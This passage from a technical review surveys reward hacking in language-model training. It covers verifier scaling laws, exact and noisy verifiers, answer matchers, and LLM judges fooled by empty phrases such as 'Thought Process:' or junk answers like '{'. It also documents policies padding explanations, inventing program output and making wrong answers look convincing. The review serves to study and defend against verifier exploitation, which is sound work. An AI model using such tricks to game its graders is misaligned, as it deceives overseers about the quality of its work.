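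Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ reflects how much the comparisons for one question help with others. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(2pM)$, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better. A developer should therefore let the policy drift further when there is more data, but only slightly. Doubling the data raises the sensible $K$ by about 0.7.

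They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish steeply under either fit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers, so the law still needs testing with reinforcement learning.

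All of these experiments treat another model's score as the true score. One of Gao and colleagues' questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked a sponge when it had 10 answers to choose from and a pothole when it had 30,000. The gold model also scored the pothole higher, at 0.55 against 0.48 for the sponge.

### An access-control task with an exact score

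*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the correct answer can be calculated. An access policy, called a gate, is an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the target domain. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and work out exactly which features determine each decision.

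The model being trained sees a request and has to explain the decision. Suppose a gate blocks a request because a guest is trying to delete something on an outside domain, and those three features are the only smallest set that guarantees a block. The exact score depends on precision $P$, the share of cited features that matter, and recall $R$, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. It combines them as

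$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites the three features scores 1. One that cites all ten has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.3, so it scores 0.46.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made this score worse in seven ways and trained a model on each version. Before training, they used a set of test explanations to measure each verifier's selection error and the average gap between its scores and the true scores. Selection error is the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The sign of the gap shows whether the verifier scores explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

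Every run below started from a true score of 0.731. Two numbers in the last column are the results of two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: is the stated decision right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
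| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated gate with one rule missing | about 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a separate check on the training gates.)

The sufficiency proxy is the clearest case of reward hacking. Citing every feature always settles the decision, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the proxy score on unseen gates was 0.940, although the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only verifier also doesn't penalise unnecessary features, and the policy exploited it in the same way.

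Under the outcome-only check, the policy learned almost nothing, though it didn't cheat. The training algorithm compares several explanations of the same decision and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Nearly all the explanations stated the right decision and scored 1, so there was nothing to reinforce in 137 of the 150 training steps.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm. Arunkumar and colleagues had expected hacking, because at the start of training the judge gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true average was 0.731. Their check on the training gates suggested there would be no hacking, since the judge ranked explanations there fairly well and scored them slightly too low, by 0.067 on average. The check was right in this one run. But if the same judge scores one set of explanations too high and another too low, the sign of its average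 error depends partly on which explanations the developer uses to measure it.

These results are evidence against a simple link between price and gaming. All the verifiers returned verdicts immediately throughout training, so neither delay nor availability can explain why some runs went well and others badly. Price can't explain it either, because a checker that runs an outdated gate is about as cheap as one that tests sufficiency, yet the outdated gate did no harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

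The paper's title is a little misleading about total damage. Random misreading at 15% is a pessimistic error, but it damaged the policy about as much as the optimistic sufficiency proxy did. The claimed asymmetry is in damage per unit of selection error, after allowing for steps in which a verifier provided no learning signal. On that measure, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

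The likely size of the damage is still unclear. In the original runs, training on the sufficiency proxy left the true score 0.218 below that of exact training. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with other software and settings, every run again showed damage, but the amount ranged from 0.017 to 0.096. They tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it. Every policy had at most 4 billion parameters and did one narrow task.

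Even an exact score can fail to measure what it is meant to. On real access policies, the padding model had the highest average $F_1$ of all the models, because citing nearly every feature lowers precision only slightly when most features matter.

### The dispute over noisy verifiers

If verifiers make mistakes anyway, how many can training tolerate? Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers.

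Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they reversed every result for some groups of attempts at the same problem, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one point of clean training. With 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it fell substantially. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval with 20% of groups reversed runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

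Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on long sums and made the verifier accept any answer that contained a certain word. With "Certainly", the model improved for a while and then stopped. With "python", its accuracy fell almost to zero. It learned to write a program for the sum and then invent the program's output, and the verifier accepted these answers because they contained "python".

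These papers studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues chose at random which groups to reverse, and made a new choice each time a problem came up. Because the errors did not depend on how the programs were written, they mostly cancelled out. The errors in the arithmetic experiment were systematic. They depended on what the model wrote, so the model could learn to produce them.

The effect of random error depends on the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR) through a simple formula:

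$$J = 1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}$$

$J$ is the $s-\alpha$ of the previous section, the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If both error rates are 20%, $J$ is 0.6 and the average training signal is 60% as strong as with a perfect verifier, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. At $J = 0$ the average signal is zero, and below that training favours wrong answers.

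Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once one separates errors that a policy can exploit from errors that it can't. But $J$ doesn't fully determine the outcome even when errors are random. They cite an experiment in which one model still reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems when 40% of the questions had reversed scores, compared with 76% without noise. Another model collapsed when 30% of the scores were reversed, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.4.

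The effect of random errors also depends on how they fall within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts instead of whole groups, the best score fell by 3.6 points. These errors change which attempt in a group looks best. This may also be why random misreading did so much harm in the access-control task, where the verifier had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features and so misread at least one in about 80% of explanations.

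Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous than systematic false positives. If a mathematical answer checker rejects 0.5 because the reference answer is 1/2, a policy can learn to write fractions. Egashira and colleagues trained two models with a verifier that rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, the other repeated English words until the language detector misclassified its answers, and both still learned arithmetic.

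A systematic false positive lets the policy score well without being right. The harm depends on how common the triggering behaviour is at the start and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. Egashira and colleagues measure the second factor by the average true advantage of answers containing the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when they accompanied wrong answers and to a plateau when they accompanied correct ones. Rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers usually died out before the policy learned to exploit them.

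A verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how well training with it will work. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one with a verifier that accepted near misses in only one direction. The second verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it gave worse results, probably because it taught the model to guess consistently high or consistently low.

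The coding experiments also include verifiers that made their own mistakes. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with an LLM judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was only 0.704, and its score then declined while the judge's own scores kept rising. This looks like overoptimisation, though they did only one training run with each judge and did not establish how the policy raised the judge's scores. Training tolerated the random noise they tried much better than it tolerated the small judge's errors.

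A developer who has an accurate but expensive verifier may not need it at every step. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten was mostly enough to get past a plateau, which would avoid about 90% of its cost. With a trigger that caused collapse, using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten only slowed the decline, and preventing the decline required using it in one step out of two. The models often kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

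### Checking a verifier before training

Finding a verifier's blind spots before training costs much less than discovering them after they have ruined a model. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error on test outputs whose true order is known, which doesn't require a policy. A short trial run can then show how often the verifier gives every output in a group the same score. This would have revealed the problem with the outcome-only check.

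Most tasks have no exact score, but developers can construct pairs in which one output is clearly worse. For example, they could add irrelevant reasons to a good explanation or break one case in a working program. A verifier that scores the damaged version higher is making an error that a policy might learn to exploit. The test reveals such errors only if someone thinks of the right kind of damage. The sufficiency proxy would have looked much better if the test outputs had not included padded explanations.

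Fuzzing automates part of this search. In software testing, it means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers by altering answers in ways that should make them fail, such as contradicting the final answer, printing the expected output without computing it, or putting a wrong value in a tool call. Ray ran the altered answers through verifiers with deliberate bugs and through stricter versions. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none.

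Rerunning the cases after each repair shows which repairs matter. Requiring a marked final answer in each mathematics response cut the false positives from 100 out of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. When a simple search program optimised its answers against the buggy mathematics verifier, it reached an average score of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of those answers.

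Ray also reports that random queries to the buggy verifiers found an exploit within two attempts in 94% of trials for mathematics and 98% for tool calls. These rates are not strong evidence that queryable verifiers are easy to game, because he drew the attempts from a fixed pool of templates. If 87% of a pool are exploits, two random draws will find one 98% of the time. The same search found no exploits in the strict verifiers, which were just as queryable.

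He wrote most of the bugs himself, so these rates are weak evidence about real verifiers. He also tried three existing tools. One of them, Math-Verify, accepted 10 of 60 supposedly wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a mistake depends on the task's rules. Another tool accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A fuzzing report therefore has to include how many cases the verifier could parse, as well as its two error rates.

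An evaluator that passes a check before training can also become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers therefore need to repeat the check on the policy's latest outputs as it improves.

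## Checking mathematical answers: fixed rules and learned verifiers

Developers now teach language models to reason largely by training them on problems with known answers, many of them in mathematics. The model being trained, called the policy, writes out a solution, and a verifier compares the solution's final answer with a reference answer. This comparison is harder than it looks, even though the verifier doesn't have to solve the problem. A correct answer can be written in many ways, and over millions of attempts the policy may happen to produce a wrong answer that passes.

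In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested fixed rules and language models as verifiers. They measured each verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, then trained policies against several of the verifiers.

### How a rule-based matcher works

The matcher first has to find the final answer. Developers usually tell the policy to put the answer in a box with a standard formatting command, which the matcher can search for. The matcher then tidies the text, for example by removing spaces, and compares it with the reference answer.

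The simplest matchers compare the two answers character by character, so they treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Better ones convert both answers into mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal, often within a small numerical tolerance.

Algebra doesn't help when the match depends on other knowledge. A matcher needs a rule about units to treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal. A programmer can add one, but other problems need other rules. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things out of $n$. The matcher rejected the policy's answer, $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, although the two are equal. It also rejected an angle of 45° because the reference was $\pi/4$.

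Small differences in set-up can greatly change how many correct answers a matcher accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of widely used matchers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers that the matcher was supposed to handle.

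Matchers occasionally accept wrong answers too. The same audit found a matcher that accepted answers off by 1 whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, probably because its tolerance was a percentage. This mistake is hard to exploit, since a policy first has to get within 1 of the right answer.

### What the rules reject

Two measures separate the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts:

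$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}} \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct answers accepted}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, and a matcher accepts 516 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones. The matcher's precision is 99.2%, but its recall (the sensitivity $s$ in the section on LLM judges) is 86%. It rejects 84 correct answers, so the model's measured accuracy is 52% instead of 60%.

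Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label whether each one matched the reference answer. Two people then labelled 1,000 answers, some from a science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (κ = 0.93).

On the mathematics datasets, all three matchers that they tested had a precision of about 99% or higher. Recall was lower, especially for the matcher that only compares strings. These are the figures for answers from the strongest model they used:

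| Matcher | Average recall on four mathematics datasets | Recall on the hardest of the four | Recall on general science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERL (compares strings) | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math (parses expressions) | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify (parses expressions) | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The 86% that Huang and colleagues give in their introduction applies only to the weakest matcher. A matcher that parses expressions makes about half as many false rejections.

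Recall also falls as the policy gets stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on answers from two models that reason at length and was higher on answers from weaker models. Stronger models solve more of the complicated problems, whose answers are harder for rules to match.

False rejections harm training more when they are concentrated on the same problems. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between matcher failures across eight attempts at the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. If the reference answer is written in an awkward form, the matcher may reject all eight attempts, including the correct ones, so the training algorithm has no correct answer to reinforce. In another study they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and fixing such errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

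### The hybrid verifier

Since an acceptance by the rules is almost always right, Huang and colleagues only send rejected answers to a language model for a second opinion. This hybrid verifier accepts an answer if either the rules or the model accepts it. If the rules have a recall of $s_r$, and the model accepts a share $m$ of the correct answers that the rules reject, the combined recall is

$$s_r+(1-s_r)\,m$$

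Their main experiment combined Math-Verify with a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) that they had not trained as a verifier. On DeepScaleR, their training dataset, Math-Verify had a recall of 93.5%, and the small model accepted half of the correct answers that Math-Verify missed. The formula gives a combined recall of 96.8%, which is what they measured. Precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%, because the small model can add false acceptances but can't remove any.

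They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each verifier. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 at the best checkpoint with the rules alone, and to 57.3 with the hybrid. Training longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap.

The hybrid added 25.7% to the training time. A run took about three days on 32 GPUs. If that was the time with rules alone, the hybrid used about 590 extra GPU-hours, or about $1,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. This seems a reasonable price for a gain of 2.3 points, although more than a third of the gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems.

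### A better verifier that was easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues then trained the small model to be a better verifier. They had it judge answers to 1,000 problems, kept about 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on those. On answers that the rules rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

To see whether the policy was exploiting the verifier, they scored the answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint with GPT-4o as the oracle, their stand-in for the truth. The fine-tuned verifier's scores stayed close to the oracle's for about 450 training steps, during which the policy made about 3.7 million attempts. Then the verifier's scores rose sharply, and the oracle's later fell steeply. A short trial run would not have revealed the problem.

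The policy had learned to submit junk answers, some a single symbol such as "{" and others long strings of gibberish. On one problem, the correct answer was 0.3, but the verifier accepted "{". Its written reasoning treated "{" as {0.3}, the set containing only 0.3, and then treated a set with one member as equivalent to that member.

Huang and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science. These are the scores of the best checkpoint in each run:

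| Training data | Rules alone | Hybrid without reward hacking | Hybrid with the fine-tuned verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

(The last row is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on which the policy scored 36.4 before training. In the last two rows, the hybrid without reward hacking used General-Verifier, a fine-tuned model from another group.)

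On DeepScaleR, a developer who noticed the problem and kept the best checkpoint would have lost little compared with using rules alone. But fine-tuning also offered little gain. Inside the hybrid, it raised recall on DeepScaleR from 96.8% to 97.3% and lowered precision from 98.6% to 98.3%.

It is less clear that fine-tuning caused the failure. Huang and colleagues also tested each verifier on 13 types of junk answer to 471 problems. The model accepted 12.3% of them on average before fine-tuning and 18.8% after. But even before fine-tuning, it had both weaknesses that the policy exploited, accepting 23.6% of single-symbol answers and 20.8% of gibberish. Fine-tuning raised the rate for single symbols to 29.5% but halved the rate for gibberish.

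Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the untrained model's mistakes. At least two other explanations are possible. One is that the fine-tuned verifier was given the question, whereas the untrained models were not and were instructed to reject nonsense such as random strings. Another is luck. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with another judge in which training collapsed in 5 of 10 repetitions, mostly into empty answers, so one clean run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. General-Verifier, which had two clean runs in the table, accepted 18.1% of gibberish.

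### Verdicts without written reasoning

All the learned verifiers discussed so far are generative, meaning that they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A discriminative verifier gives only the verdict. Huang and colleagues tested two fine-tuned discriminative verifiers from the xVerify family, which accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the junk answers.

A policy trained with the larger of the two verifiers did not hack it. The verifier's average score stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best hybrid with a generative verifier.

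The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because this discriminative verifier has 3 billion parameters, twice as many as the generative one that the policy hacked, and Huang and colleagues report its run only up to step 550, 100 steps after the other run went wrong. Size doesn't explain the results on junk answers, though, because the verifier that accepted only 0.1% of them has half a billion parameters.

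They offer two reasons why discriminative verifiers might be harder to fool. A verifier that writes out its reasoning has more chances to be misled by an answer, as with the set containing 0.3. Training only on verdicts may teach a model to ignore how an answer looks. Discriminative verifiers should also be cheaper to run, since they write only a few words per verdict.

### One-word answers that fool large judges

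Huang and colleagues mostly used small models as verifiers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in much larger models, after one of their training runs collapsed. The verifier in that run was Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and had access to the reference answers. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the verifier marked about 90% of the responses correct.

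They then tested other judges with ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The worst case is the highest false positive rate for any one response on any of five benchmarks.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | κ with human labels on ordinary answers |
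| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better. But high accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee robustness. Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people almost as often as GPT-4o does, yet accepts more than four times as many empty responses.

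Qwen2.5-72B also did much worse than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of the response they are supposed to judge. Removing the question from the prompt should prevent this, and it mostly did. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH benchmark. On a benchmark of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers match, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

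Whether the prompt includes the question probably also explains an apparent conflict between the two papers. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of their junk answers, but their prompt for untrained models left out the question.

Using more computation does not reliably reduce false positives. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts, which made each final verdict more than five times as expensive. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

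Their results also complicate the case for discriminative verifiers. In the main test, they told the general-purpose judges to output only YES or NO, and Llama 3 70B still accepted four fifths of the empty responses. Specialised training isn't enough by itself either, since General-Verifier and Omni-Judge, which were trained as verifiers but write some text before their verdict, accepted 9.7% and 14.3% of them. The most robust verifiers in both papers were trained on labelled verdicts and output only a verdict. They also differ from the other verifiers in other ways, so this combination may not explain their robustness.

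GPT-4o's result matters for the earlier experiments because GPT-4o was the oracle. People had checked its labels on ordinary answers, but those checks are weak evidence of how it handles junk. The finding that the policy hacked the fine-tuned verifier still stands, since an oracle that accepted some of the junk would have understated the problem. The result is a greater concern for the run with the discriminative verifier, because a trick that fooled both models would have left their scores in agreement, though the policy's rising accuracy on AIME makes that unlikely.

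### Repairing a verifier with worthless examples

For their repair, Zhao and colleagues started with a public dataset of 160,000 answers and verdicts, which other researchers had used to train a verifier called Multi-sub RM. They had a model write 20,000 new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. A typical example is the statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average". They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data.

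The repaired verifier accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, with a worst case of 2.9%. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples, so the verifier had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. Its κ with human labels was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so it hadn't become too strict either.

Most of the improvement, however, came from the original dataset. Multi-sub RM, which uses the same base model without the extra examples, already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. The extra examples mainly lowered the worst-case rate, which had been 11.5%. The verdicts in the original dataset came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two thirds of empty responses. The dataset presumably still worked because Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on ordinary attempts are accurate.

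Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired verifier only on fixed responses, not by training a policy against it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier also looked good until step 450 of training. New tricks are also easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the three English phrases among their original ten, and found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a solution to half of the GSM8K problems.

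### Why DeepSeek used rules

In much larger training runs for its V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules wherever it could, because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). When answers were too free in form for rules to check, a learned reward model compared them with the reference answer.

For R1, the reasoning model that followed in January 2025, DeepSeek used no learned reward models on reasoning tasks. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. The policy received one reward for a correct answer, checked by a matcher or, for programs, by test cases, and another for putting its reasoning in the required format.

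Cost probably wasn't the deciding factor in choosing fixed rules over a learned verifier for R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million in total. An LLM judge would have cost about $16,000 at $0.003 per verdict, the price in the rubric system for code repair. Guo and colleagues put the cost of the whole run at $202,000. A learned verifier becomes more expensive if developers have to keep retraining it as the policy finds the verifier's mistakes.

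The example of reward hacking given by R1's developers involves a different kind of evaluator, a reward model for helpfulness that had no reference answer. The scores it gave rose during training while the policy got worse at programming contests. The developers therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. The experiments by Huang and by Zhao are better evidence about verifiers that have a reference answer.

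In those experiments, the matcher was the cheapest evaluator and the hardest to game. To pass it, a policy has to produce something very close to the reference answer, which the policy is not shown. A learned verifier is also given the reference answer, but a policy can pass by causing the verifier to make a mistake. The matcher's low cost is slightly misleading because someone has to write the reference answers first. Delay and availability were much the same for every verifier, as in the access-control task.

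The matcher also rejects some correct answers, but it can still make fewer errors of both kinds than an LLM verifier. In a comparison on MATH problems, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. $J$, which determines the strength of the training signal when errors are random, was therefore 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the LLM verifier.

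Fixed rules cannot grade a task such as writing, which has no reference answer to match. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek trained R1 on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

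## Judging answers without an answer key

Many tasks have no reference answer, but developers can still show an LLM judge the question and an answer and ask whether the answer is correct. A model can also produce its own training signal this way, by judging its own answers and training on the verdicts.

A judge without an answer key has to solve the problem itself or rely on how convincing the answer looks. In the second case, training a model against the judge may make wrong answers more convincing without making them less common. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether this happens.

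### Training a model on its own verdicts

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model gave four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged its own answers. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, training made the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

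GSM8K does have reference answers, and Zhou used them to audit the judge. A program compared each final answer with the reference, but neither the judge nor the training algorithm received the result, so training did not reward the policy for exploiting the program's mistakes. Zhou calls this held-out evaluator a hidden anchor.

These are the results on 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs:

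| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Gap | about 51 points | about 74 points |

More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers. Training with the judge's verdicts as the reward then widened it. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the reference, the gap barely changed and accuracy rose by three points, so the training method alone doesn't explain the widening.

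The effect doesn't appear every time. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose in only three of five runs, by 16 to 21 points. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five.

### How large the gap can get

As in the section on LLM judges, let θ be the share of answers that are correct and $q$ the share that the judge accepts. Wrong answers that the judge accepts push $q$ above θ, and correct answers that it rejects pull $q$ down, so the gap is

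$$q-\theta = (1-\theta)\,\mathrm{FPR} - \theta\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

Before training, θ was 0.209, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was about 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. In one run, training raised the false-positive rate to 0.906 and left the other numbers almost unchanged, widening the gap to about 0.72.

The gap is largest, at $1-\theta$, when the judge accepts every answer, making the false-positive rate 1 and the false-negative rate 0. This ceiling follows from arithmetic alone, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. The empirical finding is that training came close to the ceiling, with a gap of 0.74 out of a possible 0.80.

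Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and making it answer in a short structured format. The model can solve most of these problems, but under these conditions it got four fifths of them wrong. With normal reasoning, accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The judge was still unreliable in this setting. In one run, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were few of them.

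So the 74-point gap is a poor estimate of what would happen to a model that reasons normally about school mathematics. But a model that reasons normally can still show a large gap if the problems are hard enough. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned normally about recent programming problems and solved only about 27% of them. Choosing the best of 16 programs by the model's own verdicts raised the gap from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only to 29%. Developers most want models to improve on hard problems like these.

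### Why other judges accepted the same errors

Zhou gave the trained policy's answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. These are the shares of wrong answers that each accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

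Across three runs, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of wrong answers on average after training.

The policy had therefore learned more than the quirks of one judge. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, but contained bad arithmetic. They didn't use empty phrases like those that fooled the verifiers in the previous section.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If looking more plausible makes an answer more likely to win each judge's vote, it also makes the answer more likely to win under any rule that counts votes, whether by majority or unanimity. Requiring more votes makes the panel stricter, but the panel will still accept answers that look right to every member.

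Shared errors explain only part of the panel's failure. If the three judges had made independent mistakes, they would still have unanimously accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of the wrong answers, compared with the 55% they did accept. Most of the failure came from how lenient each judge was on its own. None had more than 14 billion parameters, and each could write at most 256 tokens, too few for much working out. Stronger judges with a higher token limit might have done much better.

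Training directly against the unanimous panel didn't improve accuracy, and the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, also accepted more of them, up from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers even when Zhou told it to work out the problem before giving a verdict and to reject an answer if it was unsure.

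In a stricter procedure, called commit-first judging, the judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and it could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The judge accepted just 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished writing its own gave the same rate, and the judge accepted 97% of correct answers.

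A commit-first judge settles on its own answer before grading the policy's, so it accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. If the policy's answer doesn't influence the judge's solution, the judge's false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as judge, so the limit was about 7%. The measured rate was lower because two solvers that are both wrong often give different answers.

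Zhou attributes the improvement to this independence, but extra reasoning may account for some of it. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode turned on.

The suppressed reasoning also makes the repair look better than it might be in practice. The same Qwen3-4B model solved 93% of the problems as judge and about 20% as policy. If both had reasoned normally, they would probably have made many of the same mistakes, and the judge would have accepted them. Zhou notes that the method depends on the judge and policy making largely independent errors.

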